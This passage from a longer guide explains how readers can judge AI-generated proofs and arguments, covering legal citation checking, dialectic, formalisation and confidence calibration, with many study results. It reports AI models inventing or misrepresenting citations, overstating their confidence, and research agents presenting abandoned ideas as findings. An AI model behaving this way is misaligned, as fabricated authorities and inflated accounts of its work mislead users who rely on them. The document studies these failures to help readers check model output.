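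Digesting a proof can also make it much shorter. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about points at distance one in the plane, mathematicians including Timothy Gowers and Daniel Litt posted what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version". In Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has reduced the argument of a 49-page paper from the October release to half a page. Nobody has yet shortened the Riemann Hypothesis proof in this way.

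A human author does some of this work while searching for the proof. Tao points out in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* that slow human proofs also produce expertise, new questions and a record of instructive dead ends. A machine's proof comes without them, and few people have much incentive to supply them, because mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, as Cohn (2026) notes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) warns that libraries maintained by AI agents grow faster than anyone can read them, and finds it unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read. Perhaps the community knows that the result is true but doesn't know why.

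Models may take over much of the explaining. Tao expects them to improve at exposition, though he considers it a less clearly defined goal than verification. He also warns that a text can be too slick, making the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A kernel can't check an explanation, but a reader can test one by using it to predict what happens when a condition changes. The explanation of Euler's squares passes this test because it correctly predicts the result for n² + 1.

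### Which decisions need the reason why

Anyone who wants to use a theorem only as a premise just needs to be certain that it is true. The mathematician Ken Ono says in Head Topics that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann Hypothesis. Their conclusions now hold without that assumption, although nobody can yet explain the proof. A mathematician who wrote one of these papers only has to check that it assumes the hypothesis itself, not a stronger version. Likewise, a programmer who relies on the zlib theorem to recover compressed data doesn't need to understand its proof.

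Extending a theorem usually requires understanding why it is true. The wording of the zlib theorem doesn't show whether its size limit is necessary or just made the proof easier, but someone who understands the proof can see where it uses the limit.

A result can be useful to one person simply because it is true, and to another only if it supplies a method. In October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. According to Engadget, hundreds of papers are based on the hypothesis. If the disproof is right, those papers rest on a false premise, regardless of why the hypothesis fails. An engineer who wants a faster program still needs the algorithm itself, and a proof that one exists may not include it.

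Cohn doubts that anyone can separate usefulness from understanding, because people who lack understanding tend to ask for the wrong thing. The Yang–Mills dispute supports him, since it is about whether OpenAI proved the statement people wanted. But mathematicians agreed that the Riemann Hypothesis was the right question long before anyone answered it, so his claim that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all" is too strong in that case.

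Before trying to understand a machine's proof, a mathematician also has to judge whether that is possible. In Head Topics, Litt distinguishes a proof that is badly explained from one too complicated to read in a lifetime. He expects many people to work through the first kind with AI's help, but thinks the second would only make them more confident of something they already believed.

Tao has proposed that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even after formal verification. This is a reasonable rule for a journal, whose readers hope to learn from the proof, but a programmer who only needs the theorem to hold can use it without an explanation.

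## Judging arguments that cannot be proved

People often ask language models about law, medicine, policy, history or conduct. In these subjects the premises come from observation or general acceptance, so even a good argument is only plausible. A reader can still test such an argument by questioning it, a skill Aristotle called dialectic.

### What dialectic is good for

Aristotle, in *Topics*, gives three uses for reasoning from endoxa. It trains the mind, and it helps in everyday discussion, because someone who knows what people think can argue with them from their own opinions. It also helps in philosophy and the sciences, because people who can raise difficulties on both sides of a question see more easily what is true and false. He adds that this reasoning is useful for examining a science's first principles. Nothing in the science comes before its principles, so one has to discuss them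 through the opinions people generally hold about them.

In the training, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, one person defended a thesis while another asked yes-or-no questions, trying to derive a contradiction from the answers. A related exercise tested people who claimed to know a subject. The questioner didn't need to know the subject, because anyone who does must have consistent beliefs about it, so a contradiction was enough to refute the claim. This is encouraging for someone who questions a model about an unfamiliar subject. But Aristotle often insists that "dialectic does not prove anything", and failing to find a contradiction doesn't show that the answers are true.

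Scholars disagree about whether dialectic can reach first principles. According to George's summary of the dispute in *Dialectic and Proof in Topics 1.2*, G. E. L. Owen thought that methods starting from endoxa (accepted opinions) could establish these principles, and Terence Irwin thinks that a "strong" form of dialectic can establish some of them. Robert Bolton believes that dialectic only examines principles, and C. D. C. Reeve that it clarifies them. Robin Smith translates the key passage without any mention of a road to the principles. Dow, who regards dialectic as primarily a tool of inquiry, also denies that it produces knowledge of first principles. *Aristotle on dialectic and definition in scientific inquiry* takes the middle position that accepted opinions supply a preliminary account of the thing under study, from which inquiry can start.

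The cautious readings seem right about what the method can do, whatever Aristotle meant. Questioning can remove contradictions from a set of opinions, but two incompatible sets can each be consistent. We then need outside evidence to choose between them.

### What to ask of a plausible argument

Suppose a tenant moved out of a flat 45 days ago, and the landlord has kept the 1,000 deposit because of a worn carpet. The lease requires the landlord to return the deposit within 30 days "unless the tenant has caused damage". The tenant reads in a language model's output that the landlord has to pay, because a court once held that wear on an eight-year-old carpet is not damage.

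Instead of a proof, the tenant can ask for premises specific enough to check, a conclusion that would follow if they were true, and an answer to the landlord's best objection. If the last step doesn't strictly follow, the tenant can write down the missing rule as another premise and ask how likely it is to be right.

When a conclusion follows from its premises, a reader can estimate the argument's strength from how likely each premise is. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances that each is false, whether or not the premises are independent. With four premises that are each 95% likely, the conclusion is at least 80% likely. With ten, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, and with twenty it falls to zero. A long argument can therefore guarantee less than a short one, even if it looks more thorough. Adding material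 strengthens a case when it supports one of the premises or gives a separate argument for the same conclusion.

### Tracing each factual premise to its source

The model may have invented the court decision in the tenant's argument. The decision may be real but about something else. Or it may support the tenant but come from another country or have been overturned since. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, calls these failures of existence, fidelity and applicability. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation supports a claim only if the cited authority justifies the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and in the relevant kind of proceeding.

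Language models still invent citations, the error that gets the most attention. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the free default in ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations and counted one as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated case at that GPT-4o release's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

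The rate also varies between models of the same period. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, the best models almost never invented laws or sections when answering from memory, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of the citations the researchers could check.

Checking only whether a cited source exists misses most errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions to answer without internet access and classified 5,140 of the legal norms they cited. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but didn't support the claim, and 1.6% didn't exist. An existence check would have caught only about one in thirty of the faulty citations. GPT-5.4 did best, with 90.3% correct, and the weakest model got 23.1%. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, which could cast doubt on the results, but a legal team that checked a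 sample of its verdicts norm by norm agreed with 91% of them.

A model's references to legal precedents may need more careful checking than its references to statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked 189 model answers to bar exam questions and found that 66.9% of the references to precedents were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of those to laws.

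Scholarly answers have the same problems. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their references were invalid. *BizSage* (2026) checked the references in surveys written by research agents. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, cited only five nonexistent references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. The developers of a competing system made this comparison, so the ranking deserves some suspicion, though anyone can look up the references.

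Giving a model access to sources helps, but a seller's assurance does not replace checking the answers. Manrique and colleagues cite a study in which commercial legal research tools marketed as "hallucination-free" gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, and according to Vaquill (2026), a company that writes about legal AI, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026. The increase doesn't measure how often models err, because it also depends on how many people use them and how many errors judges notice. Charlotin records misrepresented authorities as well as invented ones, and for one UK tribunal case of November 2025 he lists four misrepresented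 authorities and one fabricated one.

### Letting a model check the sources

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested how well a model can check citations for a reader. He took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted some of them by substituting a different case or changing only the page number. The model received the passage and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the claim.

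The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When the citation gave the right case but the wrong page, they caught 37% to 61% in the opinions and 52% to 83% in the briefs. They tended to accept any page on the right topic. Legal analysts agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "wrong" pages may have supported the claim, but that disagreement is too small to explain the misses.

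A warning is stronger evidence of an error when the model rarely flags good citations. In the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 36.5% of the wrong pages and 4.1% of the right ones, so a warning from it multiplied the odds of an error by 8.9. GPT-4o flagged 60.6% of the wrong pages but also 34.9% of the right ones, so its warning multiplied the odds by only 1.7. When Opus 4.6 did not flag a page, the odds of an error fell by only about a third, because it passed 63.5% of the wrong pages and 95.9% of the right ones.

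Models that can search legal databases still raise many false alarms. On brief excerpts in which Liu and colleagues had planted errors, a GPT-5 agent caught 84.4% of them with an F1 score of 55.0%. F1 combines the share of errors caught, R, with the share of warnings that are correct, P:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Solving for P gives about 41%, so roughly three in five warnings were false. A few of those may have flagged real mistakes, since the agent also found errors that were already in the original briefs. Others probably occurred because the agent couldn't access the source. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) finds that reported hallucination rates in law depend heavily on how complete the database used for checking is, so a case missing from a free database may still exist.

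A model's warnings can help the reader decide what to look up first. For any citation that the conclusion depends on, the reader should open the source, find the passage, and check its date and jurisdiction.

### Asking for the opposing case

Once a model has argued for the tenant, the conversation is full of reasons to keep taking that side, and the experiments with false theorems showed that models are less critical of what looks like their own suggestion. The tenant should therefore open a new session, give the same facts without the first answer, and ask for the strongest case that the landlord may keep the deposit.

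If the model's second argument, for the other side, is as persuasive as its first, the persuasiveness of either is not evidence of who is right. A good case for the tenant raises the odds that the tenant is right only to the extent that the model would have written a worse one if the tenant were wrong. If the model argues both sides equally well, the odds are multiplied by a factor of 1, which leaves them unchanged. The second argument is still worth requesting because it may include something the first left out, such as a clause that defines "damage" or a later decision on carpets, which the tenant can look up.

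The next test is to push back in the original session, first without a reason ("Are you sure? I think the landlord is right") and then with a good one, such as a burn from an iron that the carpet also has. Good advice should stay the same after the first challenge and change after the second. If the model changes its answer both times, its final answer mostly reflects what the tenant said last. If it never changes its answer, it may be ignoring the facts.

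Apparent authority can also mislead a model. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, with or without a citation, and measured the share of answers that contained hallucinations. On average, adding a citation, real or invented, raised that share. Every model's rate was highest when a true claim came with an invented citation. In some other conditions, an invented citation lowered the rate, by 6.5 percentage points for a Claude model and 13.9 for a Llama model. The average increase is still a good reason to leave unchecked references out of a question to a model.

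### Finding the premise that decides

After collecting both cases, the reader supposes each premise false in turn and checks whether the conclusion still holds. The tenant's conclusion would fail if the lease allowed 60 days, but the tenant can settle that by reading the lease. It would also fail if the wear counted as damage. The two sides disagree about that premise, so the tenant should spend most of their effort on it.

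Partial formalisation does the same thing mechanically. Someone translates the rules of a contract or rule book into logic, and a program called a solver checks what follows from them, much as Prover9 did in the syllogism competition. For the lease, let L mean that more than 30 days have passed, D that the tenant caused damage, and P that the landlord must now pay. The clause becomes

(L and not D) → P.

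To test whether P follows, one uses the solver to check whether the clause, the known facts and "not P" can all be true together. If L is the only known fact, the solver finds a case where they are all true and D is true as well. This shows that the argument is missing the premise "not D", that the tenant caused no damage. Once that premise is added, no such case remains, so P follows.

That last inference is proved from the premises supplied, but somebody had to choose the formula and decide whether D was true. The solver can't check the carpet's condition, and it has no information about laws outside the lease that might override the clause.

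The formula is also open to dispute, because it doesn't settle what happens if there is damage. "Unless" could mean that the landlord then owes nothing, or that the landlord may deduct only the cost of repair. If the damage comes to 200, the tenant gets nothing back on the first reading and 800 on the second. A solver can search for cases where two translations give different results, and a lawyer can then decide which result fits the contract without having to read the logic.

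Accuracy figures for such systems have to cover the translation as well as the solver, because a conclusion that depends on ten clauses needs all ten translated correctly. The low scores that Wang and colleagues measured on research theorems are a poor guide to leases, which are simpler. Lawyers with no stake in the product would give a better estimate by encoding the same clauses without seeing the model's version, then comparing results on realistic cases.

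### Consulting someone with independent knowledge

Some questions are still open because they call for judgement. In research, for example, somebody has to decide which evidence would answer the question and when there is enough of it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credits for experiments. It could search the web, but couldn't find the answer there. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

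The agents reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on logistics. Both authors found the literature reviews impressive and the initial hypotheses similar to their own, but they rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. After a few ways of detecting a change in the data failed, one agent concluded that no method of that type would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

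One reviewing model saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The researchers couldn't tell whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because neither paper was good. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. Someone using a model to criticise an argument should therefore ask which single objection, if correct, would overturn the conclusion.

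Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test them.

The experiment also shows what kind of expert to look for. Before it began, the team surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Those nine were well informed, but their forecasts were wrong. The authors' verdicts deserve more weight because the authors had worked on the exact questions and read the papers. Similarly, the tenant needs someone who handles deposit disputes under the same law. The tenant would do best to show that person the lease and the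 facts before the model's argument, so that the argument doesn't shape their first opinion.

### Whether general acceptance is evidence

One could object that this procedure undervalues common opinion. If nearly everyone who has considered a claim accepts it, that is a reason to believe it, and a model trained on what people write is a convenient way to learn what they accept. Aristotle's endoxa were credible for a similar reason. *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* (2010) emphasises that they command belief because of who holds them.

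Agreement among people is good evidence for a claim when each of them has some way of telling whether it is true. A hundred doctors who have each seen a treatment work provide much better evidence than one, but a hundred who all read the same textbook provide little more evidence than the textbook itself. A model that learned the opinion from their writings also adds little, because counting its agreement separately would count the same evidence twice.

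Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. On the 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the 15 models averaged 74.6% correct. If each had been right that often on every question, independently of the others, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

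A model's agreement with a common opinion could still be some evidence for it, because the model's training includes specialist work that contradicts popular beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with 95% of true common opinions and 80% of false ones, and disagrees with the rest. If an opinion is 90% likely to be true, the model's agreement raises the probability only to 91%. Its disagreement lowers the probability to 69%, because the model disagrees with false common opinions four times as often as with true ones. On these assumptions, disagreement gives the reader more reason to investigate than agreement does, provided that nothing in the question prompted the model to disagree.

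## Turning the model's confidence into a degree of trust

A language model will usually give a percentage if asked how confident it is. That percentage is useful only if the reader knows how often the model is right when it gives that figure. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

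### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each and gets six right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points.

When the stated figures vary, researchers sort the answers into bins, such as 50–59% and 60–69%, and find the gap in each bin. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share right in bin|

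The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose five answers at 60% confidence are all right, and three of five answers at 100% confidence are right. If each confidence level has its own bin, confidence and accuracy differ by 40 points in both bins, so the ECE is 40 points. If all ten answers share one bin, the average confidence is 80% and eight of the ten are right, so the ECE is zero.

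The Brier score needs no bins. For each answer, take the stated probability p, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The ten answers at 90% score

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33.

Stating 60% each time would have scored (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. In general, if a model states p for every answer and a share q of them is right, then

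Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, here 0.3² = 0.09. It is zero only when p equals q, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The first term depends only on the share of right answers, so one model can score better than another because its questions were easier.

If a model's stated confidence is 60% for every answer and 60% of its answers are right, its ECE is zero, but the confidence figures don't help a reader choose which answers to check. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

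### Getting a confidence figure, and how it can mislead

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. That is a good reason not to take the number at face value, but it can still be informative, as some of the measurements below show. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are more confident in their own answers than in a user's, largely regardless of which are correct. This is another reason to ask in a new conversation that doesn't say who wrote the answer.

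For a long argument, the reader can also ask the model for the probability that each premise is true and each step is valid. An argument can't be more likely to be sound than its least likely premise is to be true, so if the probabilities are 95% for the whole argument and 80% for one of its premises, at least one of them is wrong.

Another source is the probability the model assigns to each token, although many commercial services don't reveal these numbers. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" is a natural measure of confidence in answer B. Pre-training rewards accurate token probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

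In longer answers, token probabilities mostly reflect how predictable the wording is. If each of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 99.9%, the whole text has a probability of about 37%, whether or not its argument is valid. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that individual token probabilities in mathematical answers are often close to their maximum and are a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Combining them over the whole answer revealed small but consistent differences between correct and incorrect answers.

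A reader without access to token probabilities can ask the same question several times in separate conversations and see how often the answers agree. This fails when the model repeats the same error. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper offers a way to estimate how often that happens. Each of four models answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, then judged whether its two answers to each question were consistent. If they were, the researchers kept the first answer; otherwise, they counted the question as unanswered. The error rates below follow from the published scores.

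| Model | Right, without the test | Wrong, without the test | Right, with the test | Wrong, with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The test removed about two-thirds of the errors for the first three models, but only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined to answer about a third of the questions, which may have left it with the errors it was most likely to repeat. When its two answers agreed, they were right about 63% of the time, compared with 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, so agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer for some models than for others.

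Even when the shared answer is right, the arguments for it may be wrong. For example, ten attempts at the earlier question about squares could all rely on the same false inequality.

Counting identical answers can also understate agreement, because "within 30 days" and "no later than the thirtieth day" mean the same thing. Researchers therefore group the samples by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups,

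H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of samples in group i. If ten samples all mean the same thing, H is 0, and if they all differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. A high value is a sign of what *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as confabulation, where a model answers without enough knowledge and its answers vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. But an error that appears in all ten samples also gives H = 0. Long arguments add another difficulty, since two valid proofs by different methods may land in different groups, and their disagreement is no sign of a mistake.

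### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing both encourage models to answer when they should say "I don't know". Pre-training can't teach a model a fact that follows no pattern and hardly appears in the text. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

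Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage declining. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who select models by these scores will tend to choose models that guess.

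Ranking models by accuracy can favor the less reliable one. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When told in the prompt that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

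The arithmetic is convincing, and the test with two answers shows that a method for reducing errors can lower accuracy. But neither shows how much of the guessing comes from benchmark scores rather than other causes, such as human raters who prefer a definite answer. The argument also doesn't explain why a model overstates its confidence percentages, since a test that ignores those percentages doesn't reward overstating them.

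### What the measurements show

Calibration has varied with the model and the kind of question. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) found that the early models T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. In the same study, asking models for the probability that a proposed answer was true worked fairly well, as did training them to predict whether they knew an answer before giving one.

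*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 200 questions with four options each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model can hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

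Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the answers right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143, so the variation in its stated confidence carried information. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions as agents. In one condition, it gave 123 answers with confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right, so its error rate was about eleven times what its confidence implied. Nearly all its answers fell in this range, so its confidence did little to distinguish the doubtful ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated, and its confidence varied more.

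Calibration has been worse on proofs. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked models to fill in missing parts of proofs and rate their confidence, no model was well calibrated. In one group of models, stated confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 points, and most of these models were least accurate about themselves at high confidence levels. Two other models, however, were very likely to be right when their stated confidence was nearly total. A reader can't know which kind of model they have without testing it.

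In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a model's confidence on open research problems. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87.

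| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. The ECE was 51.3 points and the Brier score 0.351. Stating 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and stating 10.3% would have scored about 0.09.

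The figures were more useful as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). This evidence is thin, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so the nine solutions represent only about six separate successes.

The model also chose the problems itself. Choosing the problems with the highest estimates tends to pick out those where the estimate is too high, so the gap might be smaller on problems somebody else chose. These figures are also forecasts made before an attempt, which aren't the same as confidence in a finished proof. But the reason many of the attempts failed is still relevant to anyone reading a finished proof. Khaitan and colleagues report that high confidence often rested on a plausible way of reducing the problem to an easier one, which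 was then left unproved. The conjecture rated at 90% failed this way, because it came down to inequalities the model couldn't prove.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over

A model's "90%" can be accurate on one kind of question and badly wrong on another, even if the model behaves the same way on both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it states 90% for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. On routine questions, where it gets 70% right, an answer stated at 90% is right with probability

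(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 90%.

On harder questions, where the model gets only 20% right, the same formula gives 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%. The stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both cases, but a confident answer, like one that a grader passes, is less likely to be right when fewer answers are right overall.

Models have a low success rate on research-level proofs. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol made five attempts at each theorem, with up to ten rounds of criticism per attempt, and at least one proof passed the model graders for 23.6% of the theorems. The average success rate of a single attempt can't be higher than that and is probably lower. A reader with one such proof should therefore start from a probability well below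 the confidence a model might state.

The separation can also vary by subject. The same 2022 Anthropic study found that models trained to predict whether they could answer a question correctly had trouble staying calibrated on new tasks.

Recalibration corrects a model's stated confidence using a set of already checked answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. Ma and colleagues found that both greatly reduced calibration error on the kind of question they were fitted to. However, the corrections often transferred unevenly between datasets or models, working in one direction but less well in the other.

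### Keeping a record

These differences make a user's record of their own questions more useful than a published average. Before checking an answer, the user writes down the exact claim, the kind of task, the model and version, and the stated confidence. After checking it by a method that doesn't depend on the model, they add whether it was right. If checking everything takes too long, they can check a random sample, because checking only the answers that look doubtful would make the model seem less accurate than it is.

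Suppose a paralegal asks a model whether each of 50 court decisions supports a claim. Every answer comes with a stated confidence of 95%, but only 40 prove correct. For the next decision of this kind, 80% is a better estimate than 95% of the chance that the answer is correct. The same 80% would be a poor estimate for a tax calculation. Tax calculations need a separate record of how often the model's answers are correct, and so does a new version of the model.

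A few answers can be enough to show that a model's confidence is far off. If a model were right 90% of the time, it would get six or fewer out of ten right only about 1.3% of the time, so the ten answers at the start of this section are good evidence of overconfidence. But they don't give a precise estimate of accuracy, since the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. With 60 right out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%.

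Someone who asks only one legal question a year can't build such a record, but they can start from published results for similar tasks and check the answer more carefully.

### Deciding when to rely on an answer

The probability that justifies relying on an answer depends on what is at stake. Let G be the gain from relying on it if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and zero the result of leaving it alone. Relying on it gains pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

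p > L / (L + G).

If L is 9 and G is 1, the answer has to be more than 90% likely to be right. If L and G are equal, anything above 50% is enough.

The earlier loan shows that a low probability is sometimes enough to act on. Suppose the borrower's only doubt is whether the old lender charges 150 for early repayment. Refinancing saves the borrower 111.06 without the charge and loses 38.94 with it. The threshold for trusting a model's statement that there is no charge is therefore a 38.94/150, or about 26%, chance that it is right.

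The borrower could also check the answer by reading the contract. A perfect check lets someone rely on an answer only when it is right, which gains pG on average. If they would have relied on the answer without checking, the check is worth up to the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p) × L. With p at 80%, reading the contract is then worth up to 0.2 × 38.94, or about 7.80. If they would have ignored the answer without checking, the check is worth up to pG. A check is worth most at the threshold, where these two amounts are equal.

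Overconfidence can reverse the decision to rely on an answer. Suppose a right answer gains 100 and a wrong one loses 900. At GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence of 98%, relying on the answer has an expected gain of 98 − 18 = 80. At its measured accuracy of about 82%, there is an expected loss of 162 − 82 = 80. The user should then either leave the answer alone or check it. A perfect check is worth up to 82, while the hypothetical grader described earlier, which passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, would be worth only 45.50.

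It is tempting to leave the decision to the model by telling it to answer only if it is, say, 90% sure. Models don't follow such instructions reliably:

- *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions although the threshold was only 10%.
- In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an instruction written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Many reworded versions worked much better.
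- *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for errors and found that models often still answered when their own stated confidence was too low to justify it.

The four models in the test with two answers also did badly when told the stakes. When the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to three or nine points, all of them scored below zero without the consistency test, so never answering would have scored better. It is safer to ask the model for an answer and its confidence, correct the confidence using the model's record, and apply the threshold oneself.

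Most records contain too few checked answers to show that a model meets a very high threshold. If an error would do 999 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might for a lemma on which a large project depends, the threshold is 99.9%. Ruling out an error rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 checked answers without a single error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. For a mathematical claim, it is usually easier to have a proof assistant check the proof itself.

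## Keeping one's own trust in line with the evidence

A reader who corrects a model's stated confidence still has to check their own. People judge whether an argument is right as they read it, and their impressions can be as badly calibrated as a model's percentages. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured how well these impressions separate right answers from wrong ones, and have studied what changes people's trust without making it more accurate.

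### What users think a model knows

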